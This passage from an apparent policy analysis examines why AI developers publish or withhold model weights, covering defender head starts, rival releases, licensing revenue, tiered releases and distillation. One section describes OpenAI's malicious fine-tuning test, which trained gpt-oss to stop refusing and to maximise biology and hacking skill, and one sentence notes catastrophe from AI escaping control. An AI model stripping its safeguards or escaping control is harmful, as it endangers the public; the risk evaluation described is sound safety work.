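where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. The paper's baseline assumes that deployment takes about five months on average. A head start of 1.72 years, the best length under the baseline assumptions, then succeeds about 72% of the time. Two weeks, the length of Z.ai's safety delay, would succeed about 9% of the time. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, even a full year can have only an 11% chance.

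Defenders need the extra time because protecting software takes more steps than attacking it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which a developer decides when an attacker and a defender each get a new model, and the two then race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, and it then takes about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can also study the shipped patch to work out what the flaw was.

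The game measures losses on a scale where a week of attack on a completely unpatched flaw counts as a loss of 1. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had an older model, the losses fell to 9.47 and the attack frequency to 0.26. In the main case, with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks.

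The direction of this result is more credible than the numbers. Landolt and colleagues estimated how often each step succeeds by showing benchmark results to GPT-5.1 and having it play five security experts. But Commey used another method and reached a compatible result, in which immediate publication with safeguards was better than a defender-first period only when defenders started using the model before sophisticated adversaries did.

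The developer in the game is also unusually public-spirited, because its payoff counts all of the defender's losses and subtracts a penalty for delay. This amounts to setting χ at 1. A developer that bore only 4% of the harm would choose a much shorter head start, or none. The game also has no rival developers who could end the head start early by publishing an equivalent model.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

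Developers and their supporters can answer all of this by saying that a comparable model will soon be public whatever one company does. If so, withholding a model prevents little harm, and the company loses money and users. They are claiming that J in the formula is almost the same whether or not the developer publishes.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies similar reasoning to governments, arguing that no single country can contain files that people copy across borders, and that if it restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to places with less oversight. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on things that already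 exist in quantity, but they are little help in estimating how soon a second developer would match a capability that only one has. Gomes recommends building safeguards into the chips that run models, alongside legal and institutional controls, and does not conclude that developers should publish everything.

The argument that holding back a model achieves little because rivals will release an equivalent anyway depends on how many rivals there are and how close they are. Suppose ten rivals would each take a year on average to publish an equivalent, independently and with a constant chance of doing so each week. The first would publish after about five weeks on average, so one developer's restraint would give defenders five weeks. With two rivals that would each take two years on average, restraint would give defenders a year, which is long enough to patch a great deal of software. The argument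 is therefore strong for abilities that many developers have reached and weak for a model that only a few could train.

The rival's model also has to be equivalent in the dangerous skill and available to the same people, which rules out a closed model with effective filters. For example, GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score was far above Kimi K3's, so if the two scores are comparable, no equivalent at building exploits was public when Z.ai released the weights. In that case, the company could have argued only that one was coming.

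The argument also treats rivals' release dates as fixed, but each release can bring the next one forward, because other developers can build on the published weights and may lose users if they don't respond. In some cases, the prediction that rivals will release soon comes true only because developers believe it and release first.

In the worked example, two developers have equivalent models and each bears 10% of the harm. If neither publishes, each gets 80 − 50 = 30. Publishing alone would bring a developer 100 − 100 = 0, so neither has a reason to go first. But if one has already published, the other gets 80 − 90 = −10 by staying closed and 0 by publishing, so it publishes too. Each developer is better off when both withhold, but if each expects the other to publish, both will. An agreement that both trusted could keep the models closed without changing either company's profits. Such an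 agreement works only when χ, the share of the harm each developer bears, is between 0.04 and 0.2. Below that range a developer publishes whatever its rival does, and above it the developer always withholds.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint can reduce risk, although it concerns the speed of research rather than the publication of weights. In its main scenario, three laboratories race to develop more capable AI, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, the risk would fall to 6%.

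In this calculation, one laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of what a common rule would. Rivals therefore do not necessarily cancel out whatever one company gives up, but relying on a single developer's voluntary restraint would forgo most of the benefit of a common rule. The probabilities are assumptions, and if the prize for winning were smaller, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

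### Why developers who are behind publish

The formula takes profit as given, but a release also changes a developer's position against its rivals. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses a race in which each developer cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. Publishing a model brings the developer improvements from outside programmers and helps it recruit researchers, but also lets rivals learn from the work. In this race, a developer publishes if the release helps it more than it helps its best rival.

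This gives developers who are behind the strongest reason to publish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader has reached 100 and a follower has reached 80. If the follower publishes, it gains 5 from outside contributions, while the leader, which has little to learn, gains 2. The gap shrinks from 20 to 17, so the follower benefits. If the leader publishes, it also gains 5, but the follower gains 10. The gap shrinks to 15, so the leader stays closed.

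The prediction fits the present market, in which Chinese companies that trail the frontier publish their weights and the leading American laboratories mostly sell access. It also implies that a follower may stop publishing once it catches up, even if it is not worried about misuse. Mladenovic and colleagues leave out misuse and measure social welfare as total scientific progress, so their analysis bears only on the developer's private gain.

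Earlier releases followed a similar pattern. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models on a 100-point benchmark. A 10-point lead over the best existing open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would publish. This is a correlation in data from before 2025, but it suggests another way one release can lead to the next. A strong open model reduces the lead of every developer above it, so each has less to lose by publishing.

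The assumption that each developer cares only about its best rival is doubtful for the Chinese companies. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek compete for users with one another as well as with American laboratories. A release by one of them may help the other two much more than it helps OpenAI, but the analysis leaves out this disadvantage as long as OpenAI remains ahead. The analysis may therefore overstate how much a follower gains by publishing.

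Some theoretical work finds that openness could slow the race. In Gan's analysis, if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, laboratories release models after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* similarly argues that if a closed company can charge only for its advantage over the best free model, better free models make an expensive upgrade less profitable.

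Neither argument supports publishing a model that has passed a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The catastrophe in Gan's analysis comes from AI that escapes its developers' control, and the calculation has no term for criminals misusing published weights.

### Which term each cause acts on

The possible causes of continued release affect different terms in the calculation. Cloud sales, new users and competition on price affect the profit term π. Subsidies, government contracts and a state's wish for influence abroad affect s, as do any penalties for releasing a model. Rivals' releases affect J by raising the harm that happens even if a developer withholds its model, and they affect π by reducing what the developer can charge for closed access. Liability and public anger affect χ, as does a safety framework if the developer would face consequences for breaking its own rules.

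A rival's release also increases the effect of the other incentives. In the starting case of the worked example, an extra 10 of profit or state reward for publishing raises the limit on χ by 0.02, but it raises the limit by 0.1 once a rival has published an equivalent model. A subsidy or commercial advantage too small to persuade a developer to publish first may therefore persuade it to publish after a rival has.

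## What developers gain commercially from releasing weights

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then publishes the weights has to earn the money back from something other than selling the weights. It can sell hosting, use the publicity to attract investors and staff, benefit from outsiders' improvements, use the model to support another business, or reach customers through other companies' chips. These gains make up much of the profit term π in the release calculation, and each depends on the kind of company.

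### Hosting sales

Few customers can run a model with trillions of parameters themselves, so most pay someone else to run it. Alibaba benefits because it owns a cloud business. It charges customers who use its models through Alibaba Cloud, while those who run its open models in their own data centres mostly pay nothing, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Free weights let customers test Qwen and build on it before they rent any computers.

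The free version can also lack features of the paid one. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that its paid Qwen3.8-Max service is based on. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, directs users to the paid version for image input and a default context of one million tokens (word fragments that models read and write). Alibaba had previously sold its Max models only through an API. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* links the change to the market share that other Chinese companies had won with cheap open models.

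Developers that release weights risk losing hosting income to other clouds, which can charge less for running the same model because they have no training costs to recover. Some developers have still raised prices. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised its peak-hour API prices by 350% while V4-Pro stayed under the MIT licence. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400%. These cases show that a developer can publish weights and still have pricing power. How much business the open weights brought in is unclear, because demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

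### Publicity and outside improvements

Start-ups without a large cloud business use open weights partly as advertising. Moonshot was preparing to go public when it released Kimi K3. Worldwide discussion of the model probably helps with that, and may also help with recruitment. But there is little evidence that publicity leads to profit. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) contrasts the companies' fame with their finances. Publicity also becomes harder to win as more good open models appear, and shareholders eventually want revenue.

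There is better evidence that publication encourages outsiders to do more research. Habibi used activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to study the effect of Meta's release of its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023. The study excluded Meta's employees and compared about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model research with about 4,800 who had worked on unrelated software. The language-model researchers' activity dropped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then rose by an estimated 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

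LLaMA may not have caused all of the increase, because language-model research was booming at the time and the researchers' activity had started to rise before the release. More activity also does not necessarily mean improvements that Meta could use, and rivals could use whatever the researchers published.

Few outsiders can adapt a model as large as Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026). A developer can probably get most of the benefit of outsiders' work by publishing smaller models.

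### Meta's case for Llama

Meta had a different reason to release weights, because it earned its money from advertising and did not need to sell models. Habibi quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying in 2023 that Meta would build generative AI into all of its products, and that he did not expect much revenue from LLaMA in the near term. Economists call a model and the products that use it complements, because a better or cheaper model makes the products more valuable. Meta could gain from outside improvements even if nobody paid for the model. According to Forkast's *Alibaba Pioneers Revenue Share on Open Weight Models*, later Llama licences allowed free commercial use by companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, so only the largest technology companies needed special permission.

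In Habibi's theory, a company gains most from publishing a model when it owns a moderate share of the products the model could improve. A small company has few such products and does better by selling access. A company that owned nearly all of them would do most of the improvement work itself and gain little from outsiders. Even the largest technology companies are far from that point. IBM had the most patent applications in language generation, but they covered only about a quarter of the field's technical categories, and Microsoft's covered 12%.

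The data on releases fit this theory fairly well. Among 86 models from before 2025, companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than non-profit developers to publish a model with the same lead over open rivals. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to publish than other companies, which made them about as open as the non-profits. The sample is small and predates the main Chinese releases, so it is weak evidence of how a start-up like Moonshot will behave.

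Meta's later behaviour shows that this gain may not last. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. Meta still had all the products that had made Llama worth giving away, so having such products can explain why a company releases a model's weights but does not guarantee that it will release the next model's.

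### Using other companies' chips

Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July 2026 because it lacked enough computing power. American export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to buy the best chips, so a popular model can attract more customers than its developer can serve. If the weights are public, other companies can serve the rest.

More than ten companies were offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 by late August, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Some may only pass requests to another provider, but many, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, run the model on their own chips, so Moonshot pays nothing when customers use those copies.

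*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) includes this saving in its analysis. It measures openness, ω, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each unit of the finished product's performance, the developer earns εω + δ(1 − ω) and pays c(1 − ω) to run the model. Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue if the model is closed, ε is the value of the reputation it gains by being open, and c is the running cost. If performance stays the same, and ignoring the cost of preparing a release, more openness benefits the developer when ε + c is greater than δ. For example, if δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, more openness benefits the developer when c is above 0.3. A chip shortage raises c, which makes releasing weights more attractive.

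A chip shortage does not force a developer to publish its weights, though. Moonshot could give them to a few clouds under contract and keep them from everyone else, as some closed developers do. Publishing is easier because any host can start without negotiating, and the developer does not have to trust hosts to keep the weights secret. But a developer that became worried about misuse could switch to contracts and still reach customers through other companies' chips. Publishing also brings less gain if the developer gets more chips, because it can then serve the customers itself and keep all of the revenue.

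### When openness helps to keep customers

Customers who download or rent an open model can later switch to a rival. Xu and colleagues, in a November 2026 version of their paper, analyse how this affects a developer's choice of price and openness. In the first of the analysis's two periods, the developer is the only supplier. It sets a high or low fee per unit of use and chooses how open the model will be, on a scale that combines access to weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. A customer then decides how much work to put into building an application on the model. In the second period, a rival offers another model at the low fee, and the customer stays or switches.

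Using the model teaches the customer how it behaves and how best to adapt it, and in the main version of the analysis this experience is useless with the rival's model. Openness works the other way, because published tools and technical details also make the rival's model easier to adopt. The customer stays if

kQ ≥ η

where Q is how much the customer used the model in the first period, η is the model's openness, and k is how much each unit of past use reduces the cost of continuing with the same model. A lower fee increases Q. More openness increases Q too, but it also increases η.

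The developer then has three strategies worth considering:

- Harvest combines full openness with a high fee. The developer earns as much as it can in the first period and lets the customer leave.
- Defend combines a high fee with just enough restriction on openness to keep the customer.
- Dominate combines a low fee with partial openness. The customer uses the model so much that it stays even though the model is more open than under Defend.

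The table gives the developer's total profit for three values of k, calculated from the paper's formulas and the numbers in one of its illustrations.

| Strength of learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 100% of the maximum |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 86% |

Harvest is best when k is low, because customers then learn little that ties them to the model and keeping them costs too much. In this example, Defend becomes best once k passes about 0.19, and openness drops sharply at that point. Above about 0.24, experience with the model holds customers so well that the developer gains by cutting the fee to increase use, and it can be fairly open again.

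A small government subsidy for customers' use raises both of these thresholds. Some developers that would have restricted openness then choose full openness, while others that would have charged a low fee charge more and become less open. Public money for AI adoption could therefore either increase or reduce openness.

The analysis suggests another reason why a developer may become less open as it approaches the frontier. A start-up whose customers switch easily between similar models has little reason to restrict openness. If its model becomes good enough for large companies to build products around, those customers are worth keeping, and restrictions may become profitable. But this is an inference, because Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally capable. Their analysis also leaves out the possibility that a large lead could keep customers loyal without any restrictions,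 and that publishing the weights could help rivals close the gap.

It also treats openness as a matter of degree, whereas a developer either publishes a model's weights or does not. It assumes that only the developer can sell access in the first period, even when the model is fully open. In practice, other hosts can sell access to published weights and undercut a high fee. Developers have started to use licences to deal with this.

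### Charging for weights that anyone can download

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, required very large commercial users to display the model's name but not to pay. The K3 licence, on Moonshot AI's download page *Kimi-K3*, goes further. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, but a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Internal use is exempt, as is access through Moonshot or its certified partners.

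The limit counts all of the group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. 虎嗅网 points out that a start-up making $19 million a year entirely from selling model access owes nothing, while a giant cloud company needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

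Other Chinese developers have chosen different terms. The table draws on 虎嗅网 and on eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. MiniMax is another Chinese start-up.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with revenue above $20 million a year |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users with revenue above $20 million |
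| Qwen3.8-Max | Sellers of model access or AI work assistants with revenue above $50 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody (Apache 2.0 licence) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nobody (MIT licence) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody (MIT licence) |

The agreements are meant to give developers a share of the hosts' revenue. TechNode reported in early August that Alibaba planned to take a percentage from large commercial users of its next open model but had not decided how much. Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those talks were at an early stage, but some smaller cloud providers had already signed similar agreements.

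Such a deal could be valuable for a company short of chips. Moonshot charges about $15 per million output tokens, and several other hosts charge about the same. At that price, Moonshot would earn $4.50 per million output tokens from a 30% share, without using any of its own computers.

So far, licences have brought in little money. 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, below all of these limits. Most of the money would have to come from a few very large clouds, and the three in talks with Moonshot are American.

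### Whether developers can enforce the terms

The downloaded file has no mechanism to make a host pay, and Moonshot cannot see who runs the model. To get paid, the company has to rely on the law and on what else it can offer.

Large cloud providers are the easiest companies to hold to a licence. They advertise the models they host, they have assets that a court can reach, and their customers want to know that they are using the software legally. A developer would find it much harder to collect from a small foreign host or from a company that alters the model and sells it under another name. Even a cloud provider that is willing to pay has to prove how much it owes. Moonshot and the American companies had not agreed on how to audit the number of tokens sold, according to 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026).

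Hosts also have commercial reasons to cooperate. 腾讯科技 reports that Modal, a cloud company, worked with Moonshot to offer K3 on its release day, and that Together AI's partnership with Moonshot covers Moonshot's future open models. A host that refused to pay might lose this early access. But competition limits what Moonshot can charge. DeepSeek asks for no royalties, so a host has good reason to steer customers towards DeepSeek's models unless K3 is clearly better.

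Moonshot can therefore probably collect payment from the few companies that matter most to its income, and from hardly anyone else. These payments may be enough to make open weights profitable, but they do nothing to prevent misuse.

### How danger affects the gains

Most of these gains grow with a model's abilities, including its dangerous ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws is also useful to programmers and security companies, so more people want to use it and more hosts want to offer it.

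Income from a closed model grows too, and may grow faster. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, developers generally prefer to stay closed as their models improve, even if openness would greatly help their reputation. One reason is that a strong model can earn plenty from subscriptions without outside improvements. Another is that more capable models cost more to prepare for open release, partly because of the safety work.

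The commercial pressure to keep a model closed seems to come from its lead over competitors rather than its absolute ability. Habibi found that, after controlling for a model's lead over the best open model, its absolute score had almost no relationship with whether its developer released the weights. All the models studied were less dangerous than the best ones of 2026, so the result cannot rule out that developers will behave differently with more dangerous models. But it gives no reason to expect that commercial pressure will stop companies from releasing weights when several of them reach a dangerous level at the same time.

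Liability could reduce the gain from releasing weights. The K3 licence disclaims Moonshot's liability for any damage connected with the model. Such a disclaimer can protect a developer against its own users, but the victim of an attack never agreed to it. Still, attacks are hard to trace to a particular model, which probably keeps the expected cost of lawsuits low for now.

Licence deals give Moonshot a reason to care about misuse that developers without licence income lack. If criminals used K3 in a major attack, an American cloud provider might drop the model to protect its own reputation, and Moonshot would lose its share of the revenue. This incentive may be weak, because a company that uses K3 to write software is no worse off when a criminal misuses another copy.

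Governments can do more damage by closing a market. On 22 July 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, 字母榜 reports. The same day another US official, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model and of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers. Moonshot denied the accusations. A month later it was still negotiating with the three American cloud companies, so the threat had not ended their interest.

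An American ban could change a developer's decision to release weights if it applied only to companies that published dangerous models. In the worked example, the developer earned 100 by publishing and 80 by staying closed. If 25 of the 100 came from American cloud providers, the ban would reduce the income from publishing to 75, and the developer would keep the model closed even if it cared nothing about the harm. The accusations against Moonshot were about copying and chips. A ban on those grounds would give Moonshot much less reason to withhold weights, because it could lose its American income whether it published or not.

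## Keeping flagship models closed while opening smaller ones

Many developers publish the weights of some models and sell others only as a service. In a tiered release, the developer keeps its flagship (its most capable current model) closed and publishes the weights of smaller or older models. The flagship brings in revenue, while the free models attract users and outside programmers. If the flagship is the developer's first model to pass a dangerous capability threshold, tiered release keeps its weights away from people who would strip out the safeguards, even if the developer closed it only to make money.

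### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that accepts text, images and video, on 16 November 2026. Developers can use it through Alibaba's cloud for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and other users can use it through Alibaba's apps (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba did not mention publishing the flagship's weights in its launch post (박, 2026, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*). It promised only to open smaller models made with the same generation of training methods.

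The first of those, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came 18 days later. It has 35 billion parameters, uses 3 billion for each token and runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). A good home computer can therefore run it.

Alibaba also said it had changed the flagship's training to make it safer. It kept data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing the attack data probably leaves some of the danger, because the model still learns to find flaws, which an attacker must do before exploiting them. Outsiders would need hacking scores for versions trained with and without that data to tell how much removing it helped.

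Only one model in the Max line, Alibaba's top tier since January 2025, fits Stan's description of the closed weights as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. The table combines Qwen's release list with *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* and a report on Qwen3-Max by The Decoder.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | closed |
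| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | closed |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 2026 | closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | open, in a text-only version |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | closed |

Alibaba had planned to open its Max models much earlier. In February 2025, Qwen promised to release Qwen2.5-Max and a related reasoning model, QwQ-Max, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence "soon". Eighteen months later, Qwen introduced Qwen3.8 as its first openly released Max-class model, so Alibaba had not kept that promise.

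Alibaba's rival Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, as The Decoder reported. Alibaba made its exception 16 days later, in August, by publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. In *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Zhang (2026) attributed such releases to a wish to cut costs and remove barriers for users. That reason applied equally to the earlier Max models, which Alibaba kept closed, so competition from Kimi K3, not that reason, explains the timing.

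### Why Alibaba closed it

Alibaba opened one flagship model and kept the next, Qwen4-Max, closed, but size cannot explain the change. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters in their main network, and Qwen4-Max uses fewer of them per token (71 billion, compared with 95 billion for the open model), so outsiders would probably find it no harder to run.

Alibaba rebuilt three parts of the network for Qwen4 and says the average cost of a task on its internal office-work test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the small model Alibaba opened in December uses the same new architecture and can run on local machines. Rivals can therefore study a design that Alibaba might have wanted to hide, although they cannot see everything Alibaba learned about training it at full size.

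Danger is a more likely reason for withholding the weights, since Alibaba discussed cyberattacks and weapons at the launch. But Alibaba did not give either as its reason, and the model was not clearly ahead of models people could already download. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. By 박's count, Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. None of these benchmarks tests hacking, so Qwen4-Max could be unusually good at cyberattacks, but Alibaba had just removed training data that would have made it so.

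The remaining explanation is money. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* interpreted Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3.7-Max closed as a choice of revenue over reach, and noted that Alibaba had also begun charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool.

But if Kimi K3 pushed Alibaba to open a flagship in August, the stronger Kimi K3.1 should have done the same in November, and it did not. Alibaba may have found that opening Qwen3.8-Max won too few customers, or that smaller models were enough to keep programmers interested. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models that outsiders had adapted from Qwen. Alibaba first released Max weights that month, so nearly all of these must have been based on smaller models. Opening the flagship as well would have added little to Qwen's following among programmers.

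### Meta and Google

Meta had been more open than Alibaba, but it also moved toward closed models when it followed the open Llama models with the closed Muse Spark. Mark Zuckerberg had prepared investors for this on an earnings call in July 2025. He said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, that sharing them might mainly help competitors, and that models approaching superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

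Those reasons are about size, money and danger, and Zuckerberg did not say which would decide a particular release. Later results make danger the least convincing reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. In August 2026 an updated version, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Kimi K3, which anyone could download, scored 60. Releasing Muse Spark's weights at that point would probably have given attackers little they didn't already have, unless it was much better at hacking or biology than its general score suggests.

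Meta seems to have adopted a tiered approach, keeping its flagship models closed while still releasing the weights of smaller ones. In November, Reflection tested several open-weight models for biological risk, including one called Muse Glimmer, whose name suggests it belongs to the same family.

Google has kept its flagships closed while opening smaller models for longer. Its Gemini flagships are closed, and it separately releases Gemma, a family of open-weight models built with research from Gemini and small enough for developers to run on modest hardware. Google has never opened a Gemini flagship, not even the early ones, which were far less capable than today's open models, so fear of misuse cannot be the main reason it keeps them closed.

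### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI also sells access to its flagship models and publishes smaller ones, but it made publication of gpt-oss-120b depend on how dangerous it measured the model to be. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests, and noted that the company could not take the weights back once they were published. OpenAI published them on 5 August.

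*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test. The OpenAI researchers did to the model what a capable attacker might do after downloading it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

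They then compared the altered model with existing closed and open-weight models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards, in both fields. The altered model was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not add much to what open-weight models could already do. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

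The test is a good example for other developers because it measures what people can do with the weights after the safeguards are gone. A test of the model as released would have measured mainly how well its refusals worked. The test could also have given OpenAI a specific reason, under its own framework, to keep the model closed if malicious fine-tuning had taken it past the High level.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss also has limits. The company was testing its own model, and its researchers could only try the methods and data they had in 2025. Someone who downloads the model today can use better training methods and generate practice examples with newer models. The comparison with other open-weight models has the usual weakness of marginal-risk comparisons, which is that each release makes the next one look less dangerous.

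The result also doesn't show why OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and treated its reasoning version as High in biology, so that week the open model was below the company's danger threshold and the closed one was treated as having reached it. But OpenAI had kept its flagship language models closed for years before any of them reached that level. Commercial interest was enough to keep GPT-5 closed, and the danger test mattered only for whether OpenAI could open the smaller model.

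### Developers that still publish their best model

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had not adopted this arrangement for their leading models by December 2026. The table compares them with Alibaba and OpenAI. The last column gives the time between the releases of the largest open model and the flagship.

| Developer | Flagship | Largest open model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series, closed | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | more than a year |
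| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, closed (November 2026) | Qwen3.8-Max, text-only version (August 2026) | three months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | the flagship | none |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | the flagship | none, after a two-week safety delay |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | the flagship | none |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | the flagship | none |

Mistral's release of its flagship is weak evidence of what it would do with a model near the frontier. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in December, only one point more than Alibaba's new 35-billion-parameter model, according to 智东西. The releases by Moonshot and Z.ai are more informative, because their models could already do serious hacking.

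None of the four has a cloud business on the scale of Alibaba's or Google's, which fits a commercial explanation. If one of them could serve many more customers itself, it would have the same reason as Alibaba to close its flagship.

### How abilities reach smaller models

Keeping a flagship closed prevents misuse only until models that anyone can download can do the same things. In general ability, open models can catch up in a few months. In August 2026, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a consumer machine, at 52 on the Artificial Analysis index and the company's closed former flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, at 47. Alibaba had released Qwen3.7-Max no more than about four months earlier.

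Alibaba's smaller open models kept improving. By December, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis index and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20. The index has evidently changed since August, when Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, so only scores from the same date are comparable. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has over 100 billion parameters, on six benchmarks, including one for software engineering.

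Some of this progress comes from better data, designs and training methods, which a developer can use in models of every size. Some comes from distillation, in which the larger model can produce worked solutions to hard problems and the smaller one is trained to imitate them, so it doesn't have to find the methods itself.

DeepSeek measured how well this works in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the small model solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, it solved only 47%. Training on R1's examples therefore gave the small model most of R1's advantage, at about a twentieth of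 the size.

A closed flagship can raise the abilities of open models even if nobody steals its weights. Its developer can use the flagship to improve the models it publishes, and outsiders can distil it, although filters and account bans make that harder.

Dangerous abilities may not transfer from large models to small ones as easily as mathematical ability does. Long cyberattacks require a model to keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes, and smaller models may be worse at that. Small models also store fewer facts, which could make them less capable in biology. A developer can leave out attack examples when it distils its flagship, but skill at ordinary programming also helps with hacking.

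Still, the best available comparison suggests that smaller models can have dangerous hacking abilities. In Z.ai's own test, GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench than the far larger Kimi K3, so a model does not seem to need trillions of parameters to build working exploits.

Choosing which models to open based on size is therefore a poor substitute for testing each one. For example, Alibaba's removal of attack data protects people most if it also covers the smaller Qwen4 models, because anyone can retrain those without supervision. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba can also add filters and ban abusers.

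### What tiers would do at dangerous levels

If a developer releases only its smaller models openly, a model that could greatly help attackers will probably start out closed, because the most dangerous model is likely to be the flagship, which the developer wants to sell. This holds even if no one at the company recognises the danger. Such a developer is therefore safer than one that publishes its best model by default, at least for the first few months.

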